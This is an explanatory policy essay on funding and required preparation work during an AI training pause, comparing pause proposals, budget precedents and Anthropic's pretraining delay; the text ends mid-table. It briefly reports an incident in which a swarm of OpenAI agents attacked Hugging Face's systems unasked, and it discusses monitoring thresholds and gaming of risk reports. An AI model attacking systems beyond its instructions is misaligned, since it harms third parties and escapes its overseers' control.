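# Protected funding and required preparation work in the design of an AI pause

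## What an AI pause is, and why its preparation work may lose funding

An AI pause is a rule or agreement that stops or limits the training of AI systems more capable than a stated level, for a set time or until set conditions are met. People who propose one usually want time for preparation, which includes doing safety research, developing better tests of what AI systems can do, giving regulators enough expert staff, and building public defences against misuse.

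During a pause, somebody still has to fund the preparation work and carry it out, probably over several years, while other causes compete for the same money and people. Designers of a pause can try to keep the work going in two ways. One is ring-fencing, which means legally restricting money or computing power to a single purpose. The other is to make the end of the pause depend on deliverables, which are defined pieces of preparation work, each with a test for completion.

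### What a pause stops and what keeps running

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. Training sets those numbers. Clusters of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text, images and practice tasks, and software adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch so that the model performs a little better. Frontier training aims to produce models more capable than any that exist, and it can occupy a large data centre for months. Once it ends, the developer can copy the file and run it for customers without further training.

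A pause therefore need not switch AI off. Under a rule on frontier training, people can still use existing chatbots and coding agents, companies can still build products with them, and researchers can still study them. The drafter has to set the threshold above which training stops, for example by the amount of computation a training run uses or by a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. Developers also retrain existing models in small ways to repair faults, and some safety experiments involve training a model, so the rule has to state which of these it allows.

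Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes slowing AI development without halting training. Under this "pacing", companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. Amodei heads the AI developer Anthropic, so he has a commercial stake in how any slowdown works. His essay raises the question of what anyone would do with the extra time, which applies equally to a full pause. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 had no good answer, because the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use the time to advance alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

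### Why attention fades before the work is finished

Anthony Downs (1972) gave an early account of how that condition fails. In *Up and down with ecology*, he argued that American public attention to domestic problems follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, the problem exists, often at its worst, but only specialists worry about it. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. In the third, people learn what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit a great many of them. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, avoid thinking about the problem or get bored, and a newer issue is usually arriving. In the fifth, the problem stays in the background. The agencies and programmes created during the alarm mostly survive and may do some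 good, but with less money than the job requires. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created in the 1960s "War on Poverty", which still existed when he wrote but had far too little funding to reduce poverty decisively.

Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority much more than the majority, to arise from something that benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and to be unexciting or no longer exciting. He observed that interest in the causes of riots dropped sharply when riots left the television news.

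An AI pause fits this description well. Most of the harm it guards against lies in the future, while AI is useful to many people now. A pause that works also takes away the excitement. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears what a more capable swarm could do within 6–12 months. A pause on training more capable models would, as intended, make that prospect more remote, but it would also reduce the pressure to pay for preparation. Some pressure would remain, since existing models would still be running and could still cause incidents.

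The evidence for the cycle is mixed. Resources for the Future, a research institute, reviewed a decade of opinion polls and found that pollution had largely vanished from people's lists of the biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had lasted. When legislators vote on a budget each year, the loss of concern probably matters more than the lasting support, because they have to rank competing claims and approval alone does not make a claim a priority. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's idea, found that government reorganisation peaks when public concern does, or immediately afterwards. If that holds for AI, the best chance to write protections for preparation work comes when the pause begins.

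### US preparedness money after 2001

American public health is one example. The attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed moved emergency preparedness "to center stage", according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*. Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, distributed large sums to state and local health departments.

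CDC's *Public Health Preparedness* gives the yearly amounts up to 2009. The 2016 figure comes from HSToday, a homeland-security news site. The latest figure comes from *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026), a budget request by Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for more such funding. The last two figures cover only the main grant programme, so they are not quite comparable with the CDC series. The US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

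| Fiscal year | State and local preparedness ($ million) | Change from 2002 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 940 | – | CDC |
| 2003 (includes a smallpox supplement) | 1,039 | +10% | CDC |
| 2004 | 918 | −2% | CDC |
| 2005 | 919 | −2% | CDC |
| 2006 | 823 | −12% | CDC |
| 2007 | 767 | −18% | CDC |
| 2008 | 746 | −21% | CDC |
| 2009 | 747 | −21% | CDC |
| 2016 (main grant only) | 651 | −31% | HSToday |
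| 2026 (main grant only) | 735 | −22% | Trust for America's Health |

Funding in the CDC series fell slowly. If a reference programme for AI preparation started at $2 billion a year (a round number for illustration, not a recommendation) and followed the same path, it would still receive about $1.75 billion in its fifth year. By then it would have collected nearly all of the $10 billion planned for those five years. The larger losses came later, and the programme would receive $1.59 billion in an eighth year. Citing this series as proof that preparedness money collapses once a crisis passes therefore overstates the decline. Some of the decline may be sensible, if the early years paid for equipment that health departments only needed to buy once.

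These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real decline is larger. If prices rose by only 2 per cent a year, $735 million in 2026 buys what about $457 million bought in 2002, less than half of the original sum. While state and local funding shrank, funding for the national stockpile of medicines and supplies rose from $298 million in 2003 to $570 million in 2009, although it had been higher, at $645 million, in 2002. The stockpile seems to have kept its funding better than health departments did. That is a bad sign for AI preparation, which consists mostly of skilled people doing research, testing and oversight.

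A pause is in effect a public announcement that frontier AI is on hold. Nobody made such an announcement about bioterrorism in 2003, so support might fall faster during a pause than it did for preparedness. This is a guess that cannot be tested against the figures.

This boom and decline occurs in more than one grant programme and country. *Building systems for preparedness*, a review of studies from around the world, reports that donors' money for health preparedness tends to rise during emergencies and decline after the acute phase. The editorial *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025) describes repeated withdrawals of resources once an outbreak subsides. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) reports that the US agency's core funding stayed between roughly $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, while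 Congress paid for responses to particular emergencies with one-time supplements.

### The budget terms

Money for a public programme passes through several steps and can be lost at any of them. The terms below are American, but most countries have equivalents.

An authorising law first sets up a programme and may name a sum for it, such as up to $2 billion a year for the reference programme. Naming a sum usually only permits the spending. The programme still needs an appropriation, which is a law that lets a government body commit a specific amount of public money. Appropriations often cover a single year, though some last longer or are permanent. *Budget Concepts*, a plain-language guide, also distinguishes between the two kinds of law. CDC is an example of how little an authorisation secures by itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that many of the agency's programmes rest on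 general and permanent legal authority, and that yearly appropriations therefore play a central part in steering its priorities.

An appropriation creates budget authority, which GAO's *Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005) defines as legal authority to enter into financial obligations. An obligation is a commitment, such as a signed contract or a grant award. The payment that follows is an outlay. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) describes the sequence as funds provided, committed and used.

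The distinctions matter because funding can be lost between one step and the next. *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis* (McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman, 2025) reports that federal auditors found the National Institutes of Health had illegally withheld money that Congress had provided. Grants can also be terminated after they are awarded. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) recounts that in March 2025 the US health department announced it would pull back about $11.4 billion of pandemic-era funding administered by CDC. Courts blocked the terminations for the states that sued, but the litigation was still open at the end of the year.

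Earmarking, or hypothecation, assigns the revenue of a particular tax or levy to a particular purpose. A trust fund is a government account that receives such revenue, though despite the name, the government may not spend the money on that purpose. Money is also fungible, meaning that a government can use earmarked revenue to replace general funds it would have spent anyway. Suppose a government already spends $500 million a year on AI safety when a new levy brings in $2 billion for the same purpose. If it then withdraws its $500 million, funding for AI safety rises by only $1.5 billion.

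### What each device protects against

Protected funding is meant to shield a programme's inputs from budget erosion, the gradual loss of its money through cuts, inflation, delay or diversion. For instance, a multi-year commitment would spare the reference programme a wait like the one federal health agencies had for their full-year 2026 budget, which became law on February 3, four months into the fiscal year.

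Funding does not guarantee that the work gets done, however, as the same budget year shows. The administration had proposed cutting CDC's budget by about half, but Congress kept it roughly level, at a little over $9 billion. Yet by May 2026 CDC had lost about 3,600 staff since the end of fiscal 2024, roughly 28 per cent of its workforce, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). Even though the group wants larger budgets, it concludes that appropriations alone could not restore the lost capacity. An AI preparation programme could likewise keep its budget and have too few people left to run the tests.

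Requiring deliverables helps ensure that the preparation work gets finished. Suppose restrictions on training lift only when a working test for some dangerous ability exists. Developers who want to train again, and governments that want the benefits of better models, then have a reason to get the test built. In Downs's third stage, people notice what a solution requires them to give up, which normally reduces support for it. With required deliverables, the sacrifices people make during the pause also give them a reason to finish the preparation.

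Keeping restrictions in place until the preparation work is complete is a sound approach only if the work is funded. Otherwise, anyone who wants a permanent pause can get one by blocking the funding, without having to argue for it. If the work is funded but no deliverables are required, the pause can end on schedule with the budget spent and little accomplished. This is the main reason to consider protected funding and required work together. Deliverables also tempt people to declare unfinished work finished, so their wording and the choice of who certifies them matter a great deal.

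### The objection that both devices bind later decision-makers

Both devices let people who know less today constrain people who will know more later, which is a serious objection in AI. A research agenda written at the start of a pause may look misguided two years later. A required test may prove impossible to build, leaving the restrictions in place for no good reason, or it may measure the wrong thing, so that the restrictions lift when they should not. Ring-fenced money may sit unused while a more urgent need goes unmet. There is also a democratic objection, because voters elect new legislators partly so that priorities can change.

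The usual reply is that these rules can be designed so that they are easy to change openly but hard to weaken without anyone noticing. Under ordinary yearly budgeting, preparation shrinks if nobody acts, because prices rise and appropriations lapse. With protection, the work continues by default, and anyone who wants to cut the programme or drop a deliverable has to propose it, give reasons and win a vote.

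The US Prevention and Public Health Fund, created in 2010 with a permanent yearly appropriation, illustrates the difference. The administration openly asked Congress to abolish it in the 2026 budget. Congress instead directed $1.398 billion from the fund to the CDC, $212 million more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service. Meanwhile, a standing rule for automatic across-the-board cuts took $87 million from the fund without a new vote on whether to spend less on prevention. The administration has asked for abolition again in its 2027 request, and Congress is free to agree, so even a permanent appropriation binds later decision-makers less tightly than the objection implies.

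The reply is weaker than it looks, because an open vote protects preparation only if somebody is paying attention to it, and Downs's account predicts that few people will be. The protection should delay later decision-makers who have merely lost interest in a piece of work, but let them drop it quickly if they have learned that it is pointless. Drafters can't tell in advance which will be the case, but requiring decision-makers to publish their reasons before any money moves would at least give researchers and the press something to check.

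## What current pause proposals say about funding, preparation and ending the pause

Anyone designing a pause has to decide what to forbid, who pays for preparation, what the preparation has to achieve and what ends the restrictions. As of December 2026, the main proposals are vague about funding. Several include conditions for ending or loosening the restrictions, but leave the actual tests for others to write.

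The best-known proposal is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the leading developers carried on. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. They also wanted governments to create regulators and provide "robust public funding" for technical safety research, but they didn't say how much or where the money would come from. The letter included no test of whether the protocols were good enough for training to restart.

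The letter did list work to do during the pause, so Amodei's complaint about the 2023 proposals is a little unfair, even if he is right that models at the time were too weak for much of it.

### What the proposals would restrict

The strictest current proposal is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty describes an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. The treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025. Smaller runs that use more than 10²² operations would need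 approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Owners of more than about $500,000 worth of AI chips would have to move them into monitored facilities, and some research on better algorithms and chips would become illegal.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy scenarios, has proposals for the United States alone. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe them as tentative, the product of most of a week's brainstorming. The proposals would begin with a temporary halt to improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the halt by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.

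After the halt, Lifland and colleagues would have the government choose between two longer-lasting rules. It could require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for outside customers and for published safety research, or it could stop them from automating AI research with their newest models, perhaps those less than nine months old. The most ambitious option is a legal ceiling on risk, with independent assessors estimating each company's level. Lifland and colleagues think this would work best if done well, but it needs the most preparation and depends on subjective judgements that a bad or incompetent government could abuse.

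The heads of the two best-known developers published proposals on the same day, November 30, 2026, and neither wants a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Anthropic would stop, he writes, if it ever came to believe otherwise. He does want to slow down, and he offers five principles for legislation. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them as follows:

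- Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to that of employees.
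- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block training or deployment when a model reached a given level of capability without safety and security to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm.

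OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limits could move as safeguards and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The proposal builds on a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they need before crossing each threshold. In September, Altman had ruled out a halt, writing, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

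The table compares the proposals on the three remaining questions.

| Proposal | Who pays for preparation | What must be achieved | What ends or loosens the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Governments, for safety research; no amount | Shared safety protocols; new regulators | At least six months pass |
| MIRI draft treaty | A council of member states sets the budgets | Better verification; safe-design research is an aim, without a test | Members agree to change the treaty or its thresholds |
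| AI Futures Project: temporary halt | Developers bear the cost of not training | Rules under which training can resume | The government puts those rules in place |
| AI Futures Project: later options | Developers, partly in computing power | Measurements of capability, or assessments of risk | Limits change with the measurements, or risk stays under the ceiling |
| Amodei's five principles | Not assigned | Safety and security to match capability | The waiting period expires, or the authorities have no ground to block |
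| OpenAI's statement | Developers, by implication | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitoring | Developers demonstrate the safeguards |

### Who would pay

MIRI's proposed treaty comes closest to providing a standing budget. An Executive Council would set the budget, and the treaty's technical body would lead research on better ways to verify what chips are doing. The summary gives no amount or division of costs among members. The Council would decide unanimously and would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either government could hold up the budget. A programme that needs agreement from two rival governments could be even harder to fund than one that needs a yearly vote in a single legislature.

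When discussing how to enforce the research restrictions, MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, which offered civilian projects to nuclear scientists who had worked for the Soviet Union. This precedent is also relevant to preparation, because a pause would leave many skilled people without their usual work, and the preparation programme would need people with much the same skills.

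Under one option from Lifland and colleagues, developers would devote perhaps a quarter of their computing power to safety research and publish nearly all the results. This would give researchers computing power without an appropriation, but it would not fund government testers, auditors or public defences. The group also thinks the US government could start restricting development with little setup time, though preparation would make the restrictions cheaper and more effective. That is sensible in an emergency, but it means the restrictions could start before anyone had funded the preparation.

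In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. "Support" could mean money or only diplomacy.

Amodei's principles would create a lot of work for government, which would have to license the testing bodies, read the risk assessments and decide whether to extend a waiting period. Mynavi News's summary of the principles includes no public budget for this work. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI gives governments no specific role, which leaves developers to pay for safeguards. A finance ministry with money for the reference programme would get very little guidance from either company on where to spend it.

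### What would end the restrictions

The proposals do better on relaxation conditions, meaning conditions that loosen or end the restrictions once somebody fulfils them.

The AI Futures Project's temporary halt has the clearest condition for ending a pause. Lifland and colleagues call the halt a stopgap until the government has measures in place that allow training to resume. Those measures might include auditors with extensive access inside companies and an official way to assess how capable models are. Companies eager to resume training would want to see them built. The weakness is that the measures only have to exist, and no safety result has to come first, so a government in a hurry could meet the condition with poor ones.

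Their proposed ceiling on risk would tie permission to train more directly to safety. They suggest, for example, that each company keep existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, below 1 per cent a month. A constant risk of 1 per cent a month adds up to about 11 per cent over a year, so anyone adopting the idea would want to choose the limit carefully. Assessors would also need a credible way to estimate the risk, and developing one would take a lot of preparation.

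MIRI takes the opposite approach. It hopes its proposed treaty will buy time to strengthen international coordination, protect critical infrastructure and research the safe design of superhuman AI, but its summary does not specify any finding that would allow training to restart. Members would review the agreement every three years. The technical body could update the training thresholds, subject to a Council veto, and every Council member would have to agree to fundamental changes. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but the treaty's institutions could use those months to make sure the state kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence.

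This makes sense if MIRI is right about the danger, since a checklist written today might allow training to resume too early. But it would also let one Council member keep the ban in place forever, however well the research went.

A third approach is to have an audit trigger the pause. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a "conditional" treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee development above a computing threshold and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. A developer would presumably be allowed to resume after fixing the problems the auditors had found. This gives the preparation work a definite target, but limits it to faults that people already know how to detect.

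OpenAI and Amodei both want better safety before each step up in capability, but they differ on who has to act. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer has to wait until it demonstrates its safeguards. According to Diario TI, however, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Amodei would give public authorities the power to block training, but as Mynavi News describes his principles, the waiting period runs out unless an agency extends it. An agency as short of staff as the CDC might miss the deadline. A drafter could combine the two proposals by requiring the developer to show that its safeguards are adequate and giving a public body the power to refuse permission.

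OpenAI proposes that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, to help define the thresholds, but this measure also has problems. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, Diario TI reports. A model could therefore become much better at dangerous tasks while its perplexity barely changed. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures, but they come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. The company would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and the thresholds would have to rely heavily on those.

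### Anthropic's delay as a small working example

Anthropic has meanwhile chosen to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers set during training) from theft. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Small-scale internal research continues.

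Anthropic's delay covers funding, preparation and ending the pause, but only for one company. Anthropic supplies the resources itself, largely by reassigning staff. It has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others are following, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. As a result of this work, Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it now uses highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic will end the delay only when it is satisfied with its progress, and will extend it if that hasn't happened by January, as the Associated Press reports in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

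Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* rightly criticizes this arrangement because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The blog does accept that there was a delay. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on October 26, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the prospectus can only confirm that a delay happened, and does not help anyone judge whether the security work succeeded. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by publishing the standard it has to meet before January and letting its outside evaluators report whether it has done so.

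Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair measure of the commercial cost, but a less useful one for safety. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for the six weeks, which it did not, a year at the doubled pace would still bring nearly 1.8 times the progress of the year before.

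The same estimate suggests that fixed-length pauses are a weak general design. If developers speed up and safety researchers do not, the researchers face more new capability for each week of delay. Ending the pause only when the required work is finished avoids this problem, provided somebody checks the work.

OpenAI's experience shows why companies hesitate to pause alone. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and it now cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that pauses alone therefore pays for its own preparation and loses ground to its rivals.

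### The critics

Some critics think the companies want regulation because it would protect them. Freedom Bunker, a website that mocks Amodei's essay, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who argues that regulating developers with "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules and shut out competitors. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

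The first argument is only partly convincing. Amodei's principles cover companies whose models are at or near the frontier, so a video start-up would avoid most of the burden. A new company trying to reach the frontier would bear it with less money than Anthropic for auditors and paperwork. Public funding for testing would reduce that disadvantage, which is another reason to settle who pays. Le Pogam's second argument is stronger. Any regulator that can keep a pause going can also misuse it, and Lifland and colleagues have the same worry about the option they prefer.

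Tech Trenches makes a related complaint about motive. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, and the essay came out eleven days later. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, but this is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost Anthropic little, because a stock-index company was adding Anthropic to its indexes on the same day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

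Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, focuses on the voluntary version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, but can still use it for safety work. Häggström earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and he wants the car to stop.

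The comparison with the AI Futures Project supports him on the size of the step. Its suggested nine months is about twenty times as long as Anthropic's 14 days, and at least three times as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, though Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers away from making its models more capable, so the delay is only part of what it is giving up. That seems right, and the staff moves may well matter more for preparation than the six weeks, although nothing outside the company prevents it from moving those people back.

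The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes most of the principles but doubts that they can be enforced. He sees no way to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He also says that developers, to protect their intellectual property, have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. This matters if ending a pause depends on an outside evaluator's approval, because a company could withhold the evidence the evaluator needs.

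He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party, including China. He suspects Amodei would not. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would be a much weaker objection to such a pause, but his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would still apply.

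## Estimating what the preparation programme costs

Anyone asking a legislature for the reference programme's $2 billion a year for five years would have to show what the money would buy. The usual method is to list the work, estimate how many people, machines and buildings each item needs, and multiply those numbers by their unit costs.

### From a list of work to a budget

Staff are probably the largest item. A researcher's full cost includes an office, a pension, managers and support staff as well as a salary, and AI companies compete for the same people. At $400,000 each, 2,000 researchers and engineers would cost $800 million a year. Running 20,000 AI chips all year (8,760 hours) at $3 an hour each would cost about $525 million.

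Biological and cyber defences can't be costed by multiplying a unit price, but recent British plans allow a rough estimate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million goes to a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million to surveillance and medical countermeasures. The Budget also provides £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The United States has about five times Britain's population, so the same spending per person would cost five times as much in total. Spread over five years, the annual cost would about equal the British total. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $215 million a year for biological defences and $200 million for cyber defences. Scaling by population is crude, because one software fix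 can protect any number of people, so both estimates may be too high.

| Budget line | Working assumption | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff | 2,000 people at $400,000 | 800 |
| Computing power | 20,000 chips, all year, at $3 an hour | 525 |
| Secure testing facilities | Two sites at $55 million | 110 |
| Regulators | 500 people at $300,000 | 150 |
| Biological defences | British plan, scaled by population | 215 |
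| Cyber defences | British plan, scaled by population | 200 |
| Total | | 2,000 |

Apart from the British figures, the quantities and prices are placeholders that make the lines add up to $2 billion, and a drafter should replace them with real quotes. The layout still helps to find the assumptions that matter. If researchers cost $600,000 each, the staff line rises by $400 million, nearly the whole budget for biological and cyber defences. The same percentage increase for testing facilities would add only $55 million.

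### What governments spend now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main tester of frontier models. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The statement accompanying the spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST's AI work "no less than" $55 million but CAISI only "up to" $10 million of it, so NIST could spend less on CAISI and still follow the statement.

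*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) sets out a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A bill that a House committee approved in June would give CAISI $20 million a year. According to FedScoop, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a July hearing that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million.

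Britain spends much more. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and researches safeguards, received £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Spread evenly over four years, that would be £60 million a year, or about $78 million. This fits ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which says that CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI) has about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which implies a little under $60 million. The October package adds £120 million, or £30 million a year if it also covers four years.

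| Baseline | $ million a year | The reference programme is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | 10 | 200 |
| CAISI, requested for fiscal 2027 | 28 | 71 |
| CAISI, Obernolte's estimate of its needs, July 2026 | 100 | 20 |
| AISI, 2025 settlement over four years | 78 | 26 |
| AISI, with the October 2026 addition over four years | 117 | 17 |
| All of NIST, fiscal 2026 | 1,847 | 1.1 |

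A programme this size would cost more each year than NIST's entire budget. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the total for Britain's broader AI security package at more than £415 million, which would cover about a quarter of the programme's cost for one year.

These baselines leave out philanthropic grants and the developers' own safety teams. A designer should get figures for both before setting a total, because the programme might otherwise pay for work already under way or hire people away from it. The public figures include only a little developer money. AISI's Alignment Project, a research fund, had more than £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

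Anthropic's staff moves give a rough idea of the shortfall. If about 150 people are moving to safety and security work, at $400,000 each they would cost $60 million a year, six times CAISI's budget. That estimate covers only the recent transfers at one company.

### How fast a field can absorb money

Absorptive capacity is the limit on how fast a field can turn money into good research. A government can sign a contract in weeks, but training a scientist takes years, and experienced researchers who supervise newcomers have less time for their own work. Beyond that limit, extra money raises salaries, pays for weaker projects or goes unspent.

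The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of basic biological research in the United States, shows what can go wrong when research funding rises quickly and then stops growing. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that the NIH budget nearly doubled, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. The increase was 76 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices, or 66 per cent after adjusting for biomedical research costs. Growth then fell to 3 per cent in 2004 and to nothing by 2007, when the budget was worth 6.6 per cent less in real terms than in 2004.

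During the boom, applicants' chances hardly changed, because applications grew along with awards. First-time applicants for NIH's main research grant had a success rate of 21.3 per cent in 1998, 20.5 per cent in 2003 and 14.7 per cent in 2006. For experienced applicants, the rates in those years were 35.0, 35.1 and 23.6 per cent. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article by the same economists in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that applications kept rising after the money levelled off because researchers who feared losing their laboratories sent in more proposals. In 2006 NIH made 1,384 awards to first-time applicants, fewer than the 1,484 it made in 1998, when its budget was about half as large. This is probably partly because NIH raised the average value of its grants during the boom.

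Young researchers suffered most. Laboratories had hired many postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates), while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought at most 20 to 30 per cent of the larger group in the 2000s could expect academic research positions. The average age of new grant holders had also risen, from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, but that trend began long before the doubling, and the doubling did not reverse it.

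The money's effect on science is less clear. Most scientists believed that the doubling sped up discovery, but the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money, and a count of papers would miss an improvement in quality. They have much better evidence that the sudden stop hurt people than that a slower increase would have produced more research.

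NIH's budget grew by about 14 per cent a year, but the reference programme would start at more than 20 times the combined budgets of CAISI and AISI. Even if philanthropy and company teams brought existing spending to $1 billion a year, the programme would triple it at once. Staff freed by a pause would make such rapid growth easier, but under a slowdown like the one Amodei proposes, companies would still need most of them.

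### A flat budget or a ramp

Freeman and Van Reenen describe the research workforce with a simple formula:

K_t = I_t + (1 − δ)K_{t−1}

In the formula, K_t is the number of researchers in year t, I_t is the number who join that year, and δ is the share who leave each year. Suppose 500 suitable researchers are available at the start and 10 per cent leave each year. Suppose also that each $1 billion of yearly budget pays for 1,000 researchers and everything else in the first table. The formula then gives how many researchers would have to join each year under a flat budget and under a ramped one.

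| Year | Flat budget ($ billion) | New researchers needed | Ramped budget ($ billion) | New researchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1,550 | 1.0 | 550 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 200 | 1.8 | 900 |
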